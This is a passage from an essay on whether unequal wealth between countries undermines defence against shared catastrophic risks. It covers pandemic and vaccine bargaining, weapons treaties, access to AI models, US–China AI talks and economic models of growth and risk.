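The experiments can isolate one cause at a time, which is almost impossible with real countries. They show that people can fail to reach a deal that would benefit all of them, and that arguments about fairness are one reason. But they can't show how often governments would fail. A student who loses 40 euros loses an evening's wages, and she was given the money only an hour earlier. Someone playing a poor country in a German laboratory has probably grown up in a rich country, and may behave quite differently from a finance minister who has to choose between funding a virus laboratory and a maternity ward.

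Governments also answer to voters. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) let players elect representatives. Voters favoured representatives who gave little and pushed the other groups to make up the difference. Those groups mostly did, so everyone gained, but the stingy representatives' voters gained most. This experiment is closer to international negotiations than the others are, and it suggests that electing negotiators may make bargaining harder.

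The games make cooperation look harder than it is in some ways, because most players can't speak to one another, while governments can talk for years, trade favours and sign agreements. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that even a very simple form of communication improved results. In others, the games make cooperation look too easy. Players know they need exactly 120 euros, but nobody knows how much laboratory safety would be enough to prevent a pandemic. When experimenters made the target uncertain, cooperation collapsed, because players could no longer tell whether their own payment would make the difference.

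In the collective-risk game, a euro also counts the same whichever player contributes it. That fits a shared fund for vaccines or stockpiles, but it is a poor model of outbreak detection, because extra spending in Sweden can't replace a missing laboratory in Chad.

### How large are the gaps in defence?

Countries clearly differ in their capacity to deal with shared risks, though nobody measures the differences very well. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, reported in 2024 that 139 countries had an active national team for responding to computer attacks, up from 109 in its previous survey, while more than 50 still had none. In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2025, 15 per cent of respondents in Europe and North America lacked confidence that their country could respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure, compared with 36 per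 cent in Africa and 42 per cent in Latin America. These are opinions, and people in a country that has never suffered a serious attack may be too confident.

Unequal use of AI may widen these differences. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Defenders who don't use AI to find and repair software flaws may still face attackers abroad who use it to exploit those flaws. But an organisation that doesn't depend on AI systems won't stop working when one fails.

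Weak cyber defence mostly harms the country that has it. When criminals attacked Costa Rica's government in 2022, they disrupted its tax and customs systems and the president declared a national emergency, but hospitals in other countries kept running normally. The harm can spread if attackers take over poorly protected devices and use them against targets elsewhere, as they did with cameras and routers in 2016. Many of those devices belonged to people in rich countries. Cyber defence is therefore only partly a weakest-link good.

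Outbreak detection fits the description much better, and the gap between rich and poor countries has done harm. Anderson Brito and colleagues found in 2022 that 78 per cent of high-income countries had sequenced the virus's genome in more than 0.5 per cent of their COVID-19 cases, compared with 42 per cent of low- and middle-income countries. Rich countries also shared about a quarter of their sequences within 21 days of taking the sample, while poorer countries shared only 5 per cent that quickly. A delay of 21 days matters because, if cases double every four days, they grow almost fortyfold in that time.

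Late detection was disastrous in the West African Ebola epidemic. The first known patient, a small boy in Guinea, fell ill in December 2013, but health officials did not identify the disease until March 2014. More than 11,000 people died. In July 2014 a traveller brought Ebola to Lagos, one of the largest cities in the world. Nigerian doctors recognised the danger within days, and health workers traced nearly 900 contacts with help from staff of the country's polio programme. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths. Its average income was far below that of any country in western Europe, so a country does not have to be rich to stop an outbreak.

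General rankings of preparedness can also mislead, because counting laboratories and plans doesn't show whether a government will use them. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index rated the United States the best-prepared country in the world, but more than a million Americans went on to die of COVID-19.

For a weakest-link good, average capacity matters less than capacity in the places where an outbreak could go unnoticed the longest. A rich country that wants earlier warning will often gain more by paying for a clinic and a laboratory there than by improving its own. The government there also needs a reason to report what it finds. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and promptly told the world. Within days, Britain, the United States and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa, just before the region's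 main tourist season.

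## What happened when rich and poor countries negotiated over dangerous technology?

Rich and poor countries have made several bargains over dangerous technology, and the stronger side has mostly kept the promises that required little sacrifice. The gap in wealth explains much of the trouble over vaccines, while disputes over weapons and AI stem more from rivalry between powerful states. One can compare the cases by asking what each side wanted, what they agreed to, whether they kept to it, and whether unequal wealth or something else explains the result.

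### Indonesia's bird flu samples

Towards the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending laboratories working with the WHO samples of H5N1, a bird flu that kills about half the people known to have caught it. These laboratories had long analysed influenza samples, mainly from Asia, to track new strains and prepare vaccines. Indonesia had decided that it was getting too little in return for sharing the virus. According to *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, an article by the lawyer David Fidler, it was apparently reacting to a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from an Indonesian strain. The WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without the consent of the countries that supplied them.

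Indonesia wanted access to any vaccine developed from its samples. Richer countries wanted the samples without a binding duty to give anything in return, and wanted to remain free to order vaccine in advance. Indonesia withheld its samples for most of 2007, which made it harder for health agencies elsewhere to see whether the virus was becoming more dangerous. *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, by Fidler and Laurie Garrett, called the refusal "distressing and potentially dangerous". Indonesia resumed some sharing that September, but the talks on a permanent system dragged on.

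In 2009 a different influenza virus caused a pandemic, and Indonesia's fears proved justified. *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* (Fidler, 2010) describes how rich countries bought virtually all the vaccine that companies could make. The United States promised in September to donate 10 per cent of its purchases, then said in October that Americans at risk would come first. Rich countries agreed to donate only after they learned that the virus was mild and that adults needed one dose instead of two. Rich countries also distrusted one another. Canada chose a Canadian supplier because it feared that foreign governments would block exports, and Australia told its own manufacturer to meet Australian needs before shipping vaccine to the United States.

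Fidler saw no clear path to an agreement, but WHO members reached one the following year. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework of 2011, countries share samples with the WHO's network, and a vaccine company that wants a sample must sign a binding contract. *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* explains that manufacturers typically promise to give the WHO at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, or to reserve 10 per cent for it at an affordable price. The WHO has now secured about 11 per cent of the world's expected output through 17 such contracts, according to *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 contracts, but that figure probably includes contracts with universities and others that don't make vaccines.

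No influenza pandemic has begun since 2011, so nobody knows whether governments would let the promised doses leave the country. The promised share, 11 per cent, is also small. If factories made eight billion doses in the first year, it would provide one dose for fewer than a quarter of the nearly four billion people in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

The framework also has a gap that matters more each year. *Navigating the policy landscape* points out that the framework doesn't count genetic sequences as biological materials, so they don't follow the same route as physical samples. A company that can design a vaccine from a published sequence, as Moderna did in 2020, may never need to sign a contract for a sample.

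Unequal wealth explains the dispute over H5N1 fairly well, because Indonesia could neither make enough vaccine nor outbid richer buyers. But Indonesia's bargaining power came from having a virus that others needed to study, and few countries are in that position for long. If ten countries have a virus and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of insisting on terms, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one shares it without terms. In 2016 Brazil's laws made it hard for foreign researchers to get samples of the Zika virus, but the negotiations became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. American government scientists could then get samples easily.

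### Who got the COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020 the WHO, CEPI and the vaccine fund Gavi set up COVAX, a scheme to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021, enough to protect about a fifth of the people in each participating country. Poorer governments wanted doses at the same time as everyone else. Richer governments helped fund COVAX, but it did not oblige them to wait their turn, and they relied mainly on their own contracts with manufacturers, which they had often signed first.

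COVAX delivered fewer than a billion doses by its deadline. By then about three-quarters of people in both high-income and upper-middle-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with about half in lower-middle-income countries and fewer than one in ten in low-income countries, according to Our World in Data.

Those figures reflect manufacturing capacity as well as wealth. Upper-middle-income countries did as well as rich ones largely because China, which has about half of the group's population, made its own vaccines. Canada had no factory making COVID-19 vaccine, but it could afford to order several times as many doses as it needed. A country could therefore protect its people with either money or vaccine factories, but most of the poorest countries had neither.

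Both rich and poor countries with vaccine factories tended to keep the doses. COVAX had counted on the Serum Institute of India as its main early supplier, but India halted exports when infections surged there in the spring of 2021, and shipments to COVAX did not resume until November. Rich countries also blocked supplies to each other, as when Italy, with the European Union's support, stopped a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia in March 2021. Any government would have found it politically very hard to export vaccine while its own voters were dying.

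Commercial interests also influenced negotiations. In October 2020, India and South Africa asked the World Trade Organization to suspend patents and similar rights on COVID-19 products. Drug companies and several of their home governments opposed the proposal. WTO members agreed on a much narrower version in June 2022, when many countries already had more vaccine than they could use.

COVAX had delivered nearly two billion vaccine doses when it closed at the end of 2023, but only about a third of people in low-income countries ever received one. Many clinics lacked staff and refrigeration, and some people saw little reason to be vaccinated so late. An agreement that guarantees only vaccine supply would not solve those problems.

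### The Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, governments tried to agree on terms before the next pandemic. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the hardest part, Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), to an annex. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that countries can't sign the agreement until members adopt the annex, and that 60 must then ratify it.

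The bargain broadly resembles the influenza framework's. Article 12, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), requires the rapid sharing of dangerous pathogens and, "on an equal footing", of the benefits that come from them. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would give the WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests it was producing. It would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices.

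Poorer countries gained less on technology transfer, which would help them make their own vaccines. According to the Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025), the last dispute before the deal was between countries that wanted transfers to be strictly voluntary and countries that wanted stronger obligations. The final text promotes transfers "as mutually agreed", so a company can refuse to share its methods.

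The annex was due in May 2026, but members gave themselves another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals, a "federated" model from the African countries and a "hybrid" one from the European Union. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, describes the September talks for Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries. The main disagreements are about the following terms:

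| Disputed term | What many developing countries want | What the EU or other developed countries want |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with companies | Standard contracts that bind a company before it gets access | More flexible terms that depend on who is using the pathogen and why |
| Control of samples and data | Countries or regional centres keep control | Existing laboratories and databases join under common rules |
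| When companies owe benefits | During smaller outbreaks as well as pandemics | Some want access to these pathogens without promising products so early |
| When a country must report | After it has assessed the risk | Within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen |
| Which pathogens count | A closed definition, "comprised of" a list and new pathogens that meet set criteria | An open one, "including" them |

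The difference over reporting could matter a great deal. If cases doubled every four days, an outbreak would grow almost sixfold during a ten-day risk assessment, before anyone else knew about it. But countries sometimes find a new virus in a remote animal population where it threatens nobody yet, and they don't want to raise an international alarm each time. A developing-country delegate told Third World Network that their side could not accept having to share pathogens while developed countries refused to share benefits early.

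Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*, reports that the EU opposes standard contracts and that its chief negotiator has criticised a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that it was normal to want to know what each side had committed to. Buder finds that both sides' models include legally binding contracts, so the two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. They mainly disagree about how much of the wording to fix in advance and how early in research the duties should begin.

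Drug companies have taken a position close to the EU's. In *Statement 1 December 2025* (2025), IFPMA, the industry's international association, opposes tracing each sample through research and asks for flexibility over the 20 per cent. It adds that companies will keep getting materials through several channels, which amounts to a warning that they could avoid a system they disliked. European governments have their own reasons to protect an industry that employs many of their voters and supplied their vaccines in 2021, so the similarity doesn't prove that companies decided the EU's policy.

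Some people who want fairer access to medicines doubt that controlling samples will achieve it. Love (2026) argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* that a company can often get the same pathogen elsewhere, that tracking its use may be impractical, and that restrictions slow research everyone needs. He would instead impose the duty to share when a government authorises a product or allows its sale. Regulators could enforce that more easily, but a poor country that threatened to keep a vaccine off its market would mainly hurt its own people. The plan therefore needs governments with large markets to act on everyone else's behalf.

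The latest round of talks ended on 13 November 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that members claimed significant progress on access and benefits and will meet again in January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that they still aim to finish by May 2027.

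Even a finished annex would not cover the United States, which left the WHO in January 2026. American companies made two of the most widely used COVID-19 vaccines, and the US government would have no treaty obligation to let doses leave the country.

Wealth divides the two sides here more clearly than in any other case, though not perfectly. Buder lists China, India and Brazil among the 33 members of the Group for Equity, which campaigns for stronger sharing rules. All three have large vaccine industries. Ramakrishnan found that developed and developing countries agreed on some points, such as keeping the list of pathogens short at first.

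### Nuclear technology in return for restraint

Two treaties that predate the vaccine talks offered peaceful technology to countries that promised not to make weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let the five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons for the time being. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

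Most countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept that promise. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members of the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and built a bomb. It's hard to say how much of the restraint came from the treaty, because some countries, such as West Germany and Japan, also had American protection.

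The promise to share peaceful nuclear technology has worked moderately well. An international agency helps poorer countries use radiation in medicine and farming, but nuclear power stations cost so much that few of these countries have any. Disarmament has gone less far than the countries without nuclear weapons expected. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to around 12,000, mostly because Washington and Moscow made separate deals and retired some weapons by their own decision. The last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

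Unequal wealth explains little of the dispute over nuclear weapons. China was one of the world's poorest countries when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognized it as a nuclear-weapon state, a status that rich countries such as Sweden and Japan didn't get. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to sign it. But in 2008 the United States, which saw India as a partner against a rising China, persuaded the main nuclear exporters to exempt India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that don't accept full inspections. This gave India much of the civilian nuclear trade that the treaty offers to countries that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, though India had made no such promise. The strongest demand for disarmament has also come from rich and poor countries together. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the 122 countries that voted for a treaty banning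 nuclear weapons in 2017.

### The quarrel over biological exports

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, sets the same rules for all its members. They renounce biological weapons, promise not to help anyone else get them, and agree to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes as fully as possible. The last two promises can conflict, because a fermenter used to make vaccines can also grow anthrax.

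The Australia Group, made up mostly of rich countries, began coordinating controls in 1985 on exports of chemicals that could be turned into weapons. In the early 1990s it added dangerous pathogens and equipment such as fermenters. Iran, Cuba and other developing countries have long complained that the group breaks the Biological Weapons Convention's promise to share technology. Its members reply that the treaty also forbids them to help weapons programmes. They have reason to worry, since Iraq's weapons programme bought anthrax strains from an American supplier in the 1980s. India, once a critic, joined the group in 2018, when its average income was still low but its own industry had grown and its interests had changed.

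The worst known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention was by a superpower, the Soviet Union, which secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. It was also one of the three governments that looked after the treaty's documents. The convention had no inspectors who might have found the programme.

Members spent more than six years drafting rules for inspections, and the quarrel over exports slowed them down. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose secret defence work and the confidential methods of its companies. The American drug industry had lobbied hard against routine visits. A later package to strengthen the treaty combined more help for poorer countries with a scientific advisory body, but talks on it ended without consensus in December 2024.

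The gap between rich and poor countries made the biological weapons talks harder, but it didn't determine the outcome. One rich country rejected a draft agreement that other rich countries had supported, mainly because it didn't trust the inspections and wanted to protect its secrets.

### Who gets early access to AI

No treaty governs access to the most capable AI models. For now, their developers choose who can use them, sometimes after consulting a government. In June 2026, after consulting the American government, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 partners to roughly 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new partners were based in more than 15 countries, which Anthropic did not name, and many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications.

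Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by that measure makes sense if the goal is to protect as many people as possible. But only about 16 countries have that many inhabitants, so a water company in Malawi would be unlikely to qualify, however badly an attack might hurt its customers. Malawi still benefits when a partner fixes software used worldwide, provided someone there installs the patch, but this doesn't help with programs that only Malawian organisations use.

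Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. Even if only 100,000 needed them, the 200 partners would be 0.2 per cent of the total. The company planned further expansions in the United States and overseas, and expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. Waiting is therefore most dangerous for defenders who are still far from getting access when those models arrive.

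Poorer countries have also had little say in the rules for AI. In 2024 a United Nations advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven international AI initiatives, while only seven rich countries belonged to all of them. Developing countries have mostly asked for computing power, training, data in their own languages and a voice in decisions. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a $3 billion fund to help them build their AI abilities. In 2025 African governments and their partners proposed a $60 billion fund.

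The UN gave poor countries more of a voice in August 2025, when it created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence but can't tell governments what to do, and its work excludes military AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted on the panel's members, with 117 countries in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. Most rich countries supported the panel, so the vote didn't divide rich countries from poor ones.

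Developing countries have less to bargain with over AI than over viruses. Indonesia had virus samples that vaccine makers needed, but developers of advanced AI models don't need permission from a country like Malawi. Some countries have minerals, cheap electricity or large numbers of users that companies want, but none has yet used them to secure a promise of early access to defensive models.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

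The United States and China are negotiating separately. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that they had agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while China uses "AI".

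According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States and China should be able to warn each other promptly of a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also warned that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

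Those differences were clear when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If China confirms this, the agreement would go further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a whole operation in advance.

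It's too early to say whether either side will keep its promises. Officials still hadn't settled the details of the incident channel on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Neither government has agreed to limit what its companies build. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they still disagree over America's attempt to slow China down by controlling exports of advanced chips.

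The warning channel between Washington and Beijing also leaves out every other country. OpenAI took nearly 12 weeks to tell Australia about the break-in at the country's Medicare portal, and the channel would not have shortened that delay. A poorer country with fewer people watching its networks might never have learned of a similar break-in.

### What if every country were equally rich?

One way to test the two explanations is to imagine that every country had the same average income, and then to ask which disputes would remain:

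| Case | What was promised | Was it kept? | What would remain if incomes were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza samples | A share of vaccine in return for samples | No pandemic has tested it | Fear of export bans |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Doses for a fifth of each participating country by the end of 2021 | Fewer than half arrived on time | Export bans, but the same countries wouldn't always come last |
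| Pandemic Agreement | A target of 20% of output in return for pathogens | Not yet in force | Disputes between countries with and without factories |
| Nuclear weapons | Restraint in return for technology and disarmament | Restraint mostly, disarmament partly | Nearly all of it |
| Biological weapons | No weapons, and open trade for peaceful use | The Soviet Union cheated | Distrust over inspections |
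| US–China talks on AI | Warnings of serious incidents | Too early to say | Nearly all of it |

The last column is a judgement, and six cases are too few for a statistical test. The cases also influenced one another, since the people negotiating the annex remember what happened in 2009 and 2021. Still, the pattern fits the kinds of protection at stake. Wealth largely decides who goes without when countries have to share something scarce, but countries that have to give up a weapon or an advantage care more about what a rival might do.

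The annex is still unfinished even though the United States has left the talks, which is hard to explain if powerful states are to blame for every failure. The remaining countries disagree mainly about what rich ones owe poor ones. Indonesia said in November that countries did not want to depend on charity in the next pandemic, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. Corporate interests are not a fully separate explanation, since the companies with the most to lose are mostly in rich countries and their influence is partly an effect of the gap between rich and poor.

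Rival countries can still cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign against smallpox during the Cold War, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Neither had to give up a weapon to take part, and the Soviet Union kept smallpox in its secret weapons programme. A limit on advanced AI would be much harder to agree on, because each rival government would have to give up something it thinks it needs against the other.

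## Would narrowing the gap make the world safer?

Narrowing the gap would probably make the world safer if it gave poor countries better clinics, laboratories and software. It could make the world more dangerous if it let more countries build weapons, or let a hostile power catch up with the strongest one. Protecting poor countries directly against outbreaks and computer attacks costs far less than closing the income gap, but it works poorly in war zones.

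The income gap between rich and poor countries can narrow through growth in poor countries or a slump in rich ones. If incomes in poor countries doubled while those in rich countries stayed the same, the ratio would halve and the world would have more money for protection. Halving incomes in rich countries would have the same effect on the ratio but leave less money. People in poor countries can also live much longer without catching up in income, as Africans have done since 2000.

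### Do people take fewer risks as they get richer?

Economists have a reason to expect growth to make people more careful. As a family gets richer, it has a better life to lose, and another purchase, such as a second car, adds less to that life than the first did.

Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, compares research to Russian roulette. Nearly every new idea raises consumption, but each has a small chance, *π*, of causing a disaster that kills the people who tried it. Suppose a successful idea raises consumption by a fraction *g*, and people value a period of life at *v* times what they consume in it. The research is then worth the risk if

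*g* > *vπ* / (1 − *π*).

Whether people become more cautious as they get richer depends on how *v* changes, which depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. Economists describe this with a number, *γ*. When *γ* is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When *γ* is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last, and *v* rises quickly. When *γ* is below 1, *v* stays the same in Jones's model, and people never become more cautious.

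The next table applies Jones's rule to an idea that would raise consumption by 2 per cent. It sets *γ* at 1.5 and *v* at 4 for a rich country today. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), a later model of the same problem, uses the same values.

| Consumption, compared with a rich country today | Value of life relative to consumption (*v*) | Highest risk of death worth taking |
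|---|---:|---:|
| Half | 2.2 | 0.88% |
| The same | 4.0 | 0.50% |
| Double | 6.5 | 0.31% |
| Ten times | 17 | 0.12% |

The formula doesn't work for the poorest people. Below about a ninth of today's rich-country consumption, *v* turns negative, which would imply that most people in low-income countries would be better off dead. The formula is more useful for studying how one society changes as it grows than for comparing an American with a Malawian.

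The evidence that people become more cautious as they get richer is fairly good but mixed. Jones found that health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 per cent in 1960 to about 25 per cent in 2007. Two studies that tracked the value people put on life over time found that it rose roughly twice as fast as income, but a review comparing many studies found that it rose more slowly than income. Most estimates of *γ* are above 1, though some are below it. The value of *γ* matters a great deal in Jones's later work on AI. With *γ* at 1, large enough economic gains could seem worth a one in three chance of human extinction. With *γ* at 2 or more, only very small risks seemed worth taking.

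### Could faster growth reduce the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner model whether a growing civilisation can survive indefinitely. In their main model, the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises with the level of technology and falls when people give up some consumption for safety. People in a poor society spend nothing on safety because they need the money for consumption. As they get richer they spend more, and the yearly risk eventually peaks and then falls towards zero. Growth can therefore lower the total risk even if every new technology is dangerous, because it shortens the period in which people can destroy themselves but won't yet pay to prevent it. This works only if *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is above 1. Otherwise the yearly risk never falls fast enough, and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

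In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent now and peaks in about 25 years, and civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of surviving for good. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the numbers aren't forecasts. In a 2025 version of the paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

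That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- **Safety has to keep up.** In one of their own examples, dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve at their old pace, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. In an earlier version, Aschenbrenner also warned that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research soon yields less and less.
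- **The danger has to come from having a technology.** If it comes from the act of inventing something new, as in Jones's Russian roulette or Bostrom's urn, faster growth may only bring the same gambles forward.
- **Somebody has to make the right choice for the whole world.** *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that a lack of coordination could stop the risk from falling. In a forum discussion of the early version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that fear of conquest can drive governments to spend on dangerous technology however rich their people are.

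Shulman's objection is the most damaging to the hope that wealth alone will bring safety. The United States is one of the richest countries in history, yet it has left the WHO and cancelled vaccine projects while racing China to build more powerful AI. These models also deal with the wealth of the world as a whole. If Malawi became as rich as France, its government might well insist on safer laboratories at home, but that would do little to change what the American or Chinese government decides about AI.

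*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) also points out that in Jones's fuller model, growth is less valuable than safety and competes with it for the same researchers, but isn't harmful in itself. That supports paying for protection directly instead of waiting for growth to produce it.

### Development also spreads dangerous skills

The skills that make a country richer can also make it more dangerous. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, took designs for centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations back to Pakistan, which used them to make material for nuclear weapons. Khan later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if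 they faced military threats. Governments that already want a bomb may seek civilian help for that reason, so the help may not have caused all the difference.

Countries also build more high-security biological laboratories as they get richer. In 2023, the Global BioLabs project counted 51 laboratories operating at the highest safety level and 18 more planned or under construction. These laboratories can help fight outbreaks, but each one adds some risk of an accident. Growth may also increase terrorism in poor countries for a while, if Jetter and colleagues are right that terrorism peaks at middle incomes.

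Most people in poor countries could become much better off without acquiring any of these capabilities. Clean water and irrigation have hardly any use as weapons. Even in medicine, a laboratory that identifies viruses can usually kill them before testing, while one that studies how they spread has to grow them alive. Donors can pay for much of the work of identifying viruses without paying for research on how they spread.

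### Is war likelier when a rival catches up?

Power-transition theory, which the political scientist A.F.K. Organski proposed in 1958, suggests another danger. According to E-International Relations, the theory holds that a dominant state creates an international order, uneven growth keeps producing new powers, and war is most likely when a dissatisfied newcomer equals or overtakes the leader. Balance-of-power theory predicts the opposite. According to the textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War*, it holds that equal powers keep each other in check, while a much stronger state can impose its will.

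In 1980, Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the transition theory on pairs of leading powers since the 1860s. War broke out in five of the ten cases in which one power was overtaking the other, and in none of the other ten. But a world war involves several pairs at once, so the five cases are not independent. Graham Allison later counted 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Historians have disputed his choice of cases.

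In *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) found little support for the main predictions of power transition theory. They argue that no state has dominated the others for long enough to run the system in its own interest, and that power transitions are very rare. The United States overtook Britain around 1900 without a war between them. Japan's economy grew to more than half the size of America's by 1990, and the two countries remained allies. A major war can also cause a transition, as the Second World War did by ruining most of the great powers. There are too few cases to show that equality causes war, but they give some reason to worry about a rising power that wants to overturn the existing order.

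Even if the theory is right, it hardly applies to poor countries. China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, but its income per person is only about a sixth as high. If the Chinese became as rich as Americans, China's economy would be about four times the size of America's, since it has about four times as many people, and that would be an enormous power transition. Malawi's income per person could rise tenfold without alarming any great power, because its economy would still be less than half of 1 per cent the size of America's.

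### Does aid reduce violence or feed it?

Rees proposes that rich countries promote prosperity in poor ones. Aid is one way to try, but it could either reduce or increase violence. It may give people less reason to join a rebel group, but it also gives armed men something to steal. In Somalia in the early 1990s, armed men took somewhere between 20 and 80 per cent of food shipments and traded some of the food for weapons.

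*US Food Aid and Civil Conflict* (Nunn and Qian, 2014) tests whether food aid causes conflict. Wars create hunger and hunger attracts aid, so aid and conflict could rise together even if aid does not cause conflict. To get around this problem, the paper uses changes in American wheat harvests. The American government buys surplus wheat from its farmers in good years and ships much of it abroad the following year. If food aid causes conflict, conflict should rise after good American harvests, and most in the countries that regularly receive the wheat.

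Nunn and Qian studied 125 countries between 1971 and 2006 and found that 10 per cent more food aid raised a typical recipient's chance of conflict in a given year by about 0.7 percentage points, from 17.6 to 18.3 per cent. The aid mainly made small civil conflicts last longer. It had no robust effect on whether civil conflicts began or on wars between countries.

*Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* (Christian and Barrett, 2022) argues that the link between food aid and conflict could be a coincidence. American wheat production and conflict in poor countries both rise and fall slowly, so 36 years of data may contain only one or two cycles of each, which can easily line up by chance. Suppose two people each toss a coin once a decade. There is a one in eight chance that their first four results all match or all differ, although neither coin affects the other. Recording each result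 every year would give 40 rows of data but no more evidence. An abstract of an earlier version, *Revisiting the Effect of Food Aid on Conflict* (Christian), went further and said that the problem invalidated the claim that aid causes conflict. The thefts did happen, but the objection leaves the average effect of food aid unknown.

The sudden closure of USAID, the American aid agency, in January 2025 provided a different kind of test. *Aiding peace or conflict* (Rohner, Sunde and colleagues, 2026) compared African regions that had relied heavily on the agency with those that had not. According to Harris Public Policy's *Sudden USAID Cuts Fueled Rising Conflict Across Africa, New Study Finds* (2026), the study covered 870 regions from March 2024 to November 2025. Conflict had followed similar trends in both groups for 11 months before the closure. Afterwards, in the regions that had received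 most aid, conflict events rose by about 12 per cent and battles by 7 per cent. The increase was smaller in countries whose political institutions limit their leaders' power.

A second team, Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava (2026), compared 44 African countries and also found a 12 per cent rise in fighting between organised groups. According to the Center for Global Development, the same team found a rise of about 5 per cent in all conflict events, using data only up to June 2025.

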